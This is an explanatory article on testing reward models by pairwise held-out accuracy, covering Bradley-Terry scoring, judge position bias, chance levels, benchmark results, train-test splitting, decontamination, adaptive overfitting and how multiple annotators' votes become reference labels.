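# Pairwise held-out accuracy as a test of reward models

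## What pairwise accuracy measures

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Language model developers use it in place of human readers, who cannot judge as many responses as training requires. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model called the policy responds to prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to one prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the model. Some developers also use reward models to filter training data (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025).

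A reward model's mistakes pass into the product built with it, so developers test the model first, usually by measuring its pairwise held-out accuracy. This is the share of comparisons not used in training for which the model ranks the better response higher. Each comparison has one prompt and two responses, and a person or checking procedure has already decided which response is better.

### Learning a score from comparisons

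Training data comes in the same form. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical ratings, so the researchers asked them which response was best instead. When two responses are compared, the preferred one is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests, to turn such choices into scores. It gives each item *i* a hidden strength *p_i* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applies this to reward models by writing each strength as the exponential of a score *s*, so that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

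$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}} = \sigma(s_c - s_r), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference *m* = *s_c* − *s_r* is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the chosen response wins, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

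The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero, approaches zero as the margin grows, and rises roughly linearly as the margin becomes more negative. In the standard design, developers add a small linear layer to an existing language model to turn its final internal state into one number, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

### Scores and verdicts

Other reward models are ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. Such a judge receives the user's question, both responses and instructions, and writes which response is better. It may never produce a score.

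A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. This is called position bias, and scoring each response separately avoids it. A judge that always picks the first response gets 100% if the test file always lists the chosen response first, and 0% if the file always lists it second. The judge prompt that Lambert reprints includes an instruction to avoid position bias, but the model may not follow it. Testers therefore run each comparison twice, once in each order. A judge that decides by position rather than content will pick a different response each time.

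Even then, the accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) uses direct judging in both directions as its simplest baseline. On RewardBench, a public benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1-8B reached 75.2% with that baseline and 62.9% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen 3-8B's accuracy changed little, from 81.9% to 82.3%.

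Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons, and the trained policy can score responses without a separate reward model. Its implied reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute, but it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

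### Only the sign of the margin counts

For *N* comparisons, each with a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y^c* and a rejected response *y^r*, the formula is

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[s(x_i, y_i^{c}) > s(x_i, y_i^{r})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. For a judge without scores, the bracket counts 1 when the judge picks the chosen response. Here are five invented comparisons:

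| Comparison | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Margin | Counts as | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 4.0 | −2.0 | +6.0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −4.0 | 0 | 4.02 |

The model ranks three of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 60%. Comparisons 3 and 5 count equally as errors, although the rejected response scores only slightly higher in comparison 3 and much higher in comparison 5. If the margin in comparison 5 shrank from −4.0 to −0.1, the accuracy would stay at 60% while the average loss fell from 1.11 to 0.45. Raising the chosen response's score in comparison 3 by 0.2 would lift the accuracy to 80%. The average loss of 1.11 is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score, so a reward model can be more accurate than chance and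 still be badly overconfident.

Pairwise accuracy also stays the same when both scores in a comparison are shifted or rescaled together. Adding 10 to both scores in comparison 2, or multiplying both by 100, doesn't change the sign of the margin. Doubling every score in the table leaves the accuracy at 60% but raises the average loss to 1.87. Even a different shift for every prompt would leave the accuracy unchanged, so it can't show whether a score of 2 means the same quality for one prompt as for another. The Bradley-Terry loss is also unaffected by these shifts, but it does change when scores are rescaled.

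The scale of the rewards hardly matters for best-of-N sampling, since picking the top response needs only the order within one prompt. In reinforcement learning, however, the scale can affect training. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Multiplying all rewards by ten without changing the penalty would reduce the penalty's relative influence to a tenth but leave pairwise accuracy unchanged. To keep the scale consistent, Ziegler and colleagues normalised their scores to mean 0 and variance 1. A tester who cares about size as well as order can report the average margin beside the accuracy, as *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) does for eight Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 RewardBench pairs.

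### Chance levels for two and for four

The chance level for pairwise accuracy is 50%, because a model that assigns random scores without ties is equally likely to score either response in a pair higher.

Some benchmarks instead use a best-of-N format with N = 4. The reward model scores four responses, one of which is correct, and succeeds only if the correct one gets the highest score. If the model scores at random, each response is equally likely to score highest, so the chance level is 25%.

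A reward model that assigns random scores has a 1/4 chance of scoring the chosen response above all three rivals. The chance would be 1/8, or 12.5%, if the three comparisons were independent, but they all use the chosen response's score. If that score has already beaten one rival, it is probably high, so its chance of beating the second rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After two wins, its chance of beating the third is 3/4. Multiplying 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 gives 1/4.

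The 12.5% figure is right only for a judge that handles the three comparisons separately and guesses each one independently at even odds, because its verdicts don't have to fit a single ranking. This case matters because *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that introduced best-of-N as a test format beside pairs, counts a judge as successful only if it gets every separate comparison right. Under that rule, a guessing judge and a guessing scorer have different chance levels.

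### The same models on pairs and on fours

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, measured both kinds of accuracy for 24 reward model configurations. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote new prompts that each call for one of those styles. In an example about the definition of armed robbery, a lawyer drafting documents should get the terse, formal response, and somebody preparing a workshop for teenagers should get the chatty one. Each response is therefore right for some prompts and wrong for others, so a scorer that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four.

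| Reward model | How it produces a ranking | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Best-of-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | trained to output a score | 69.97 | 49.16 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | judge ranks all four at once | 69.77 | 49.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | log-probability of "YES" when asked if the response is good | 66.81 | 43.82 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | trained to output a score | 61.91 | 38.23 |
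| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | reward implied by DPO | 55.38 | 31.07 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | trained to output a score | 50.01 | 25.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | judge gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10 | 30.00 | 9.59 |

The last row is below chance, most likely because whole-number scores often tie and the formula counts ties as failures. RM-Mistral-7B is at chance here but scored 79.3 overall on RewardBench, because accuracy describes a model only on a particular set of comparisons.

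The top models' accuracy is about 20 points lower when they pick the best of four responses than when they pick the better of two. Zhou and Li correctly conclude that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily carry over to picking the best of several. But the raw drop exaggerates the difference, because chance accuracy also falls, from 50% to 25%. Skywork's 69.97% on pairs is 40% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, and its 49.16% on sets of four is 32% of the way. The models in the table also rank in almost the same order on both tasks.

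Best-of-4 accuracy can't be calculated from pairwise accuracy alone, because it also depends on how the losses are distributed across instances. At 70% pairwise accuracy, the chosen response loses an average of 0.9 of its three comparisons. If it loses all three in some instances and none in the rest, best-of-4 accuracy is 70%. If it never loses more than one per instance, best-of-4 accuracy is 10%. Skywork's 49% lies between these two extremes.

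In a starker case from RMB, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nearly equal pairwise accuracy on harmlessness comparisons (66.3% and 66.1%) but very different best-of-N accuracy (49.7% and 29.9%). ArmoRM outputs scores, which always form a consistent ranking, but Gemini served as a judge, and inconsistent verdicts may explain part of its larger drop.

The ordering of models can change as well. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 19 models on long research reports in groups of two, three and four. GPT-4.1 ranked first on pairs, with 91.87% accuracy, but eleventh at picking the best of three, with 60.14%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 81.87% on pairs to 91.30% on triplets. If each pair consisted of the best report in a triplet and one of the other two, a model that gives each report a fixed score could not do better on triplets than on pairs, because picking the best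 report requires scoring it above both of the others. But the benchmark's 160 pairs and 138 triplets are separate samples, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in ranking comes from the format and how much from the reports.

### Preference labels and correctness labels

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model's rankings match the reference labels, which may record either preference or correctness. A preference label records which response somebody liked more, while a correctness label records which response passes a check, such as whether the program runs, the final number matches, or the text avoids the letter "u" as instructed. Malik and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by this distinction. They chose correctness for their own benchmark because preference labels bring subjectivity into what developers then optimise.

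The two kinds of label put different ceilings on the score. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs in the training data. A reward model that scores 70% on labels like these may have little left to learn from them. When one program is correct and the other has a bug, Lambert and colleagues expect a good reward model to choose the correct one every time. A score of 70% on these pairs means that the model prefers the buggy program in three cases out of ten.

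Correctness labels, though, give little information about tone or about which of two sound answers is more useful. Preference labels cover both, but they also reflect the labellers' shortcuts. Ziegler's summarisation policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, whose choices matched those of human annotators on 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs, so accuracy on RMB partly measures agreement with GPT-4. RMGAP's labels fall somewhere between the two kinds. They record fit to the style requested in the prompt, and that fit holds by construction.

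The history of the test follows this change in labels. Early RLHF papers reported validation accuracy on human choices from their own data collection. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), for instance, compared its reward model with six naive baselines and reported a gain of about 1% from a second round of training. Results were difficult to compare across papers. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) measured 64.8% on Stiennon's summarisation data, within the 57.4% to 67.5% range that the original paper reported for a model of similar size, but could not reconstruct the original test subsets. RewardBench (2024) provided a shared set of comparisons, mostly with checkable reasons for the label, and ranked more than 80 models on them. RMB added the best-of-N format later that year, with prompts from real users. RewardBench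 2 (2025) used one correct response among four and mostly unseen human prompts. Scores fell by about 20 points on average, though the lower chance level would produce some of that drop by itself. The 2026 benchmarks test abilities that the earlier ones left out, and their results differ on which kind of reward model is best. The best trained scorer matched a 235-billion-parameter judge on RMGAP, but on the research reports of Liu and colleagues the best trained scorer reached 68.12% on pairs, more than 20 points behind GPT-4.1.

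## Keeping the test comparisons out of training and tuning

Developers use pairwise accuracy to predict how a reward model will rank responses it wasn't trained on. Accuracy is a poor predictor if the training data included the test comparisons or close copies of them. It also becomes less reliable when developers repeatedly use the same test to choose between versions of a model.

### Building a protected split

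The first step is to collect prompts and record each one's source dataset, which person or language model wrote it, and whether it was derived from another prompt. The later steps depend on these records.

Exact duplicates are easy to find. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) merged preference data from more than 40 public sources and dropped any record whose conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched another record. This rule keeps two comparisons that share a prompt but have different responses, and even two that have the same responses with the labels swapped. It therefore removes exact duplicates from a training set but does not separate training data from test data.

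Near-duplicates take more judgement. A developer can turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts whose embeddings are closer than some threshold. Grouping is safer than deleting, because nearly identical prompts can need opposite answers. For example, "Can I give my dog apples?" and "Can I give my dog grapes?" differ by one word, but only grapes are poisonous to dogs.

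The developer then assigns whole groups to the training, development or final test split. Everything derived from a prompt goes in the same split as the prompt, including its responses, paraphrases, translations and edited versions. In RMGAP, for instance, a starting prompt belongs in the same split as the new prompts written to fit its responses. Computing the split from a fixed identifier for each group keeps the assignment stable, so comparisons collected later go in the same split as the rest of their group.

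If a reward model will judge prompts from new sources, the developer should hold out entire datasets instead of splitting the prompts at random. Prompts from one dataset share topics, phrasing and labelling habits, so a random split puts these in both the training and test data. Holding out the language models that wrote the responses is a separate choice. Holding out a dataset leaves less data for training, and a low score on it may mean only that its comparisons are harder.

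Finally, somebody outside the training team should keep the labels of the final split, run the evaluations and log each one.

### Splitting by pair instead of by prompt

The commonest mistake is to shuffle all the comparisons and send a random fifth of them to the test split. Suppose a labeller ranks four responses to one prompt as A, B, C, D, best first. That gives six comparisons, and a random split might place them like this:

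| Comparison | Split |
|---|---|
| A over B | training |
| B over C | training |
| C over D | training |
| A over D | training |
| B over D | training |
| A over C | test |

A reward model that has learned to score response A above B and B above C also scores A above C, because scores form a single order. If the comparison of A and C is in the test set, the model gets it right without having learned anything about new prompts.

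In a large dataset of such prompts, if each comparison has a 20% chance of landing in the test split, 99.97% of test comparisons share their prompt with at least one training comparison. Many can also be deduced from the training data. A over C follows if both A over B and B over C are in training, which happens 64% of the time. B over D also follows 64% of the time, and A over D follows 89% of the time because there are more ways to deduce it. The three comparisons between neighbours (A over B, B over C and C over D) can never be deduced. Averaged over all six, 36% of test comparisons can be deduced this way.

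A model that memorised the training comparisons and guessed whenever they left the order open would therefore score about 68% on this test. On new prompts it would score 50%. Splitting by prompt removes the whole 18-point bonus. (Comparisons that share a prompt also tend to share errors, which affects the uncertainty of the result.)

### Matching runs of words

A careful split protects a developer's own test set. Public benchmarks need another check, called decontamination, because their prompts may already be in the training data the developer downloaded. Developers usually do this by matching n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, a script lists every 13-word run in the benchmark's prompts and flags any training record that contains one.

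For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues removed every record that shared a 13-word run with the opening prompt of a benchmark conversation. About 23% of the flagged records were false alarms. The team then repeated the search with runs of 5 to 13 words and included the responses as well as the prompts. Short runs match many stock phrases, so a language model reviewed the new matches, and it found no real contamination.

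Such a search misses any overlap without a long enough run of shared words. "Name a color of the rainbow", an example from RewardBench 2, has six words, so a 13-word filter can never flag it. Changed numbers also break up the runs. Changing all four numbers in the prompt "A shop sells 12 pens for 3 dollars each and 8 books for 9 dollars each. What is the total?" leaves a longest shared run of six words, so a seven-word filter finds nothing. A reward model trained on one version still has an advantage on the other. The search can miss paraphrases and translations for the same reason.

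How much could a paraphrase help? Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, deliberately contaminated language models with items from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. These are the accuracies of Mistral-7B when each leaked item appeared three times in training:

| What leaked into training | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, contaminated | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, contaminated |
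|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test questions | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Questions with the same meaning | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other questions from the same test | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Paraphrases helped about as much as exact copies, so a filter that catches only copies can leave most of the advantage. The bottom row is relevant to choosing between a random split and a held-out source. Other TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy by 59 points, while other MMLU questions raised it by only 7. TruthfulQA questions probably share a pattern that a model can learn without knowing the answers. Reward models choose between whole responses, so the gains may differ in size for them, but preference datasets can also have such patterns.

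### The Skywork-Reward case

Contamination does not always raise scores. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 public comparisons, and by October 2024 the larger one led the RewardBench leaderboard. While Liu and colleagues were writing the paper, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, one part of their data, might overlap with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B had generated those prompts. The RewardBench team suspected that the model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them, but nobody confirmed the cause.

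Liu and colleagues ran the RewardBench team's script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, and removed the matching Magpie Ultra records. The number of contaminated training prompts fell from 5,402 to 445. They retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 comparisons, and the overall scores went up:

| Test | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
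| RewardBench overall | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.1 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 |

The last two rows come from the later Skywork-Reward-V2 evaluation.

This is fair evidence that the overlapping prompts had not raised the original scores. A leaked prompt helps a reward model only if the training comparison favors the same kind of response as the test. The Magpie records had their own responses, which another reward model had ranked. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed comparisons reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but they did not examine the response pairs to check this.

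The case is much weaker evidence that contamination is harmless. Cleaning reduced the number of contaminated training prompts by 92%, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match in the training data fell by only a third, from 673 to 460. A further experiment that removed all the matching records produced almost the same scores, so the remaining matches are less worrying. Still, the cleaning also changed the mix of training data, and the gains are small. On the seven-benchmark average, the 8B model trained on the cleaned data did worse than the original, while the 27B model did better. A difference of half a point in either direction may be little more than the variation between training runs.

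The same script also found overlap in data other than Skywork's. In Preference 700K, a dataset used to train many open reward models, 15,349 prompts matched 800 RewardBench prompts.

### New prompts for RewardBench 2

Every developer has to filter their training data, and this approach fails if one of them does it badly. A benchmark's makers can instead use unpublished prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues obtained these with the users' consent through WildChat, a project that collects such conversations. They selected around 3,000 good prompts and cut them to 1,865 after further checks.

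They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations of finished language models and made sure that none overlapped. Overlap would matter because developers want to know whether a reward model that does well on the benchmark will also improve a language model's results on, say, a mathematics test. If both tests contain the same problems, a reward model that has memorised them will do well on the benchmark and also raise the language model's score on the mathematics test, so the benchmark will look more predictive than it is.

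Publishing the test data limits how long this protection lasts. Malik and colleagues planned to release the data under an open licence once a conference or journal accepted the paper. Release lets other researchers check the labels and reproduce the scores, but it also means the comparisons can end up in preference datasets and web crawls. After that, only models whose training data predates the release can be assumed not to have trained on them.

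### Leakage through the base model

A reward model can be contaminated even if its preference dataset contains no test items, because most reward models start from an existing language model, which may have been trained on test items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (November 2026) reported direct evidence of test items in such models. They gave four public base models, which are trained to continue text, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which appeared in the input.

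None of the 20 tests examined was made for reward models, but a survey by Liu and colleagues describes several reward model benchmarks that borrow problems from the same public tests. The table lists the tests alongside the benchmarks that borrow from them.

| Public test | Reward model benchmarks that use it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
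| HumanEval (code) | RM-Bench | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GPQA (science) | PPE Correctness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP (code) | PPE Correctness | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | PPE Correctness, JudgeBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| MATH (500 problems) | RM-Bench, PPE Correctness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A reward model built on ERNIE-5.5-Flash could score the correct program higher in a HumanEval comparison because that program resembles one the base model has memorised. The reward model's accuracy would then overstate how well it judges new code. This is an inference, since the study did not train or test any reward models, and further training could weaken the base model's memorisation.

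The percentages are also rough. Matching only complete items misses partial and reworded ones, so 0% doesn't prove that a base model never saw the test data. The percentages can also be too high. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande because its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, and a model shown one question can write the other without having seen it in training.

To estimate the effect on scores, Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last among the four. This method overstates the effect, because the model could probably have solved some of those items anyway.

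A reward model's developer can't remove data from a base model that somebody else trained. In practice, they can run the same continuation probe before choosing a base model, and test the finished reward model on prompts written after the base model's training data was collected.

### Using up a test set by selecting on it

A reward model's test accuracy can become inflated even if none of the test comparisons are used in training. When developers keep the version with the best test score, its lead is partly real improvement and partly luck. If they repeatedly use earlier test results to make new choices, the gains from luck add up. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

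In an extreme example, a contestant who knows nothing about the task can score about 71% on a test of 1,000 comparisons whose owner reveals only the accuracy of each entry. The contestant first submits 500 answer sheets filled in by coin toss, most of which score slightly above or below 50%. The contestant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and combines all the sheets by majority vote. The combined sheet scores about 71%, but the contestant would still have to answer new comparisons by coin toss, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

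Real developers' ideas are better than random guesses, so they need fewer attempts and their gains are partly real. But they do use public benchmark scores to choose between options. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions for their 27B reward model by RewardBench score. The standard Bradley-Terry loss scored highest at 93.8, and a variant scored 93.7. That gap is about three of the benchmark's 2,985 comparisons if each counts equally. After further rounds of data filtering, the 27B model reached 96.8. The team held that version back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward model or overfitting.

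Results from other reward models also suggest adaptive overfitting to RewardBench. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that, among 31 leading open reward models, gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably come with gains on newer benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and suggested that those developers may have tuned to the older test. Neither result establishes adaptive overfitting, because the newer benchmarks also test different abilities. Testing the models on new comparisons built with RewardBench's original method would better separate the two explanations.

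*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, a procedure that lets analysts reuse one test set more times. Analysts query the held-out data only through Thresholdout, which compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data for each query. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. The noise keeps any one answer from depending much on a single item, and the procedure stops answering once the budget runs out.

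For reward models, this scheme would work better if it compared accuracy on the final split with accuracy on a development split instead of the training data. Reward models usually score much higher on comparisons they trained on, so with training data almost every query would show a gap and use up part of the budget. Accuracy on the development and final splits differs mainly when developers have overfitted the development split.

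### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep separate development and final splits, using the first every day and the second once, before a release. This leaves fewer comparisons for each purpose, and it only works if the final split doesn't influence training or model selection. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team used a set of comparisons checked by people to pick the best version of its reward model. It also used the model's errors on that set to decide which new training data to collect, so accuracy there can't serve as a final result. The team kept another human-labelled set for occasional checks, and nothing in the pipeline depended on its scores.

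The owner of a test can slow overfitting to it by allowing each team a few submissions a year and returning a single rounded accuracy for each. Developers then learn little about what went wrong. Reporting accuracy on 20 slices tells them more, but each submission then gives them 20 results to tune against instead of one, so they overfit to the test faster.

Replacing a private test set at regular intervals gives the strongest protection but is the most expensive remedy, because people have to collect and label new comparisons each time. It also makes scores from different years hard to compare, since the new set may be easier or harder. Running a few old reward models on every new set helps separate changes in difficulty from real progress.

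A test set is hardest to keep private when the reward model is a judge that only its developer can run. To test the judge, the set's owner must send the prompts and responses to the developer's servers. The set then stays private only if the developer doesn't keep them or train on them.

One objection to a secret test is that outsiders can't audit it. They can't check whether the labels are right, whether the prompts resemble real use, or whether one developer had early access. With a public benchmark, anyone can find a bad comparison and report it.

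Owners can answer much of this objection. They can publish the construction method and a random sample of comparisons, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file before testing starts, and release the file when a new set replaces it. Anyone can then confirm that the released comparisons are the ones used for the old scores, and recompute those scores. But the fingerprint doesn't show who saw the file beforehand, and a public audit comes too late to help anyone who chose a reward model while the set was secret. For a benchmark that ranks competing products, an outside auditor should check the labels before the first score appears.

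## Turning several judgements into one reference label

Pairwise accuracy needs one chosen response in every comparison, but careful people often disagree about which response that is. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. In 39% of them, the annotators disagreed about which response was better, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Anyone who builds a test from such votes needs a rule for turning them into labels, and that rule affects which comparisons stay in the test and how high a reward model can score.

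### Eight ways to reach a label

| Method | What it assumes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | One person's choice can stand for other people's | Nothing, but disagreement stays hidden |
| Majority vote | Annotators are usually right and make separate mistakes | The minority's votes and the size of the majority |
| Unanimity filter | A label that everyone agrees on is correct | Every comparison with a dissenting vote |
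| Dawid-Skene model | Each annotator has stable error rates, independent of the others' | Much of the influence of frequent dissenters |
| Soft label (share of votes) | The voters are a fair sample of the people who matter | The idea of a single right answer |
| Agreement of two language-model judges | The judges rarely make the same mistake | Comparisons on which the judges differ |
| Program verifier | The better response is the one that passes the check | Any quality the program can't check |
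| Manual checking | The checker has the knowledge and time to find errors | Whatever the checker rejects |

Collecting one judgement per comparison is common because it is cheap. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. Each comparison has one vote, and Frick and colleagues rely on the number of voters to limit the effect of any one person's taste or carelessness. Having many voters makes the overall result steadier, but it doesn't correct individual labels.

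The Dawid-Skene model weights annotators by their apparent reliability. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and estimates how often each annotator picks A when A is better and when B is better. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two who are right 60% of the time pick B. The first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other two together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, for B. The combined odds are 9 / 2.25, or 4 to 1, for A, so A has an 80% probability of being the better response, even though a majority vote would choose B.

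Soft labels record how annotators split between the two options. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, gives an automatic scorer credit equal to the share of ten annotators who agree with it. If seven prefer A and three prefer B, picking A earns 0.7 and picking B earns 0.3. When annotators disagree, even a scorer that always picks the majority's choice gets less than 100%, so the tester has to report the highest possible score beside the actual one.

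### Majorities and shared mistakes

Three independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce these results:

| Annotators who are right | Probability | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8³ = 51.2% | right |
| 2 | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% | right |
| 1 | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% | wrong |
| 0 | 0.2³ = 0.8% | wrong |

The majority vote of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, and with five annotators it would be right 94.2% of the time. But the labels vary widely in reliability. Unanimous labels are right 98.5% of the time, while two-to-one labels are right only 80% of the time, the same as one person's vote, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two.

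All of this assumes that the annotators make their errors independently. Suppose instead that all three pick the longer response even when it is worse, and judge every other pair correctly. If pairs where the longer response is worse make up 20% of the test, each annotator is still right 80% of the time. But the majority is now also right only 80% of the time, every vote is unanimous, and adding a hundred annotators with the same habit would change nothing.

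Language-model judges are uncomfortably close to this second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that ask how one sentence bears on another, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the truth. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, against about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap, since both methods treat the votes as separate evidence. Nine judges were also worth about two votes on RewardBench pairs.

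Choosing better judges from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 RewardBench 2 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. A larger panel of six frontier models and five weaker open ones was worth 3.8 votes, but its majority vote was less accurate (91.5%, against 93.3% for the three-model panel).

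Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If three perfect judges were scored against labels that included a few mistakes, all three would be marked wrong on exactly those items, and their errors would show a correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels and saw little change for their ten open-weight judges, but those judges made many mistakes of their own. Wrong labels could matter much more for judges that are right 90% of the time.

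### Label errors and the accuracy ceiling

Let *A* be the reward model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. If the labels are equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and independently of the model's own errors, then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e$$

The first term counts comparisons where the model and the label are both right. The second counts those where both are wrong, and so agree. At *e* = 0.1, a perfect model scores 90%, a 90% accurate model scores 82%, an 80% accurate model scores 74%, and a coin toss scores 50%. Every model's distance from 50% shrinks by a fifth, and a larger test doesn't correct this. The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them become harder to detect.

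A tester who knows *e* can reverse the calculation with *A* = (observed − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a more general version for human checkers who err more often in one direction than the other. Both versions need a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from experts rechecking a random sample.

Errors in training labels can reduce measured accuracy less than errors in test labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data lowered its pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points, because training can average over random mistakes. Swapping 10% of the test labels would lower a model's measured accuracy from 70% to 66%.

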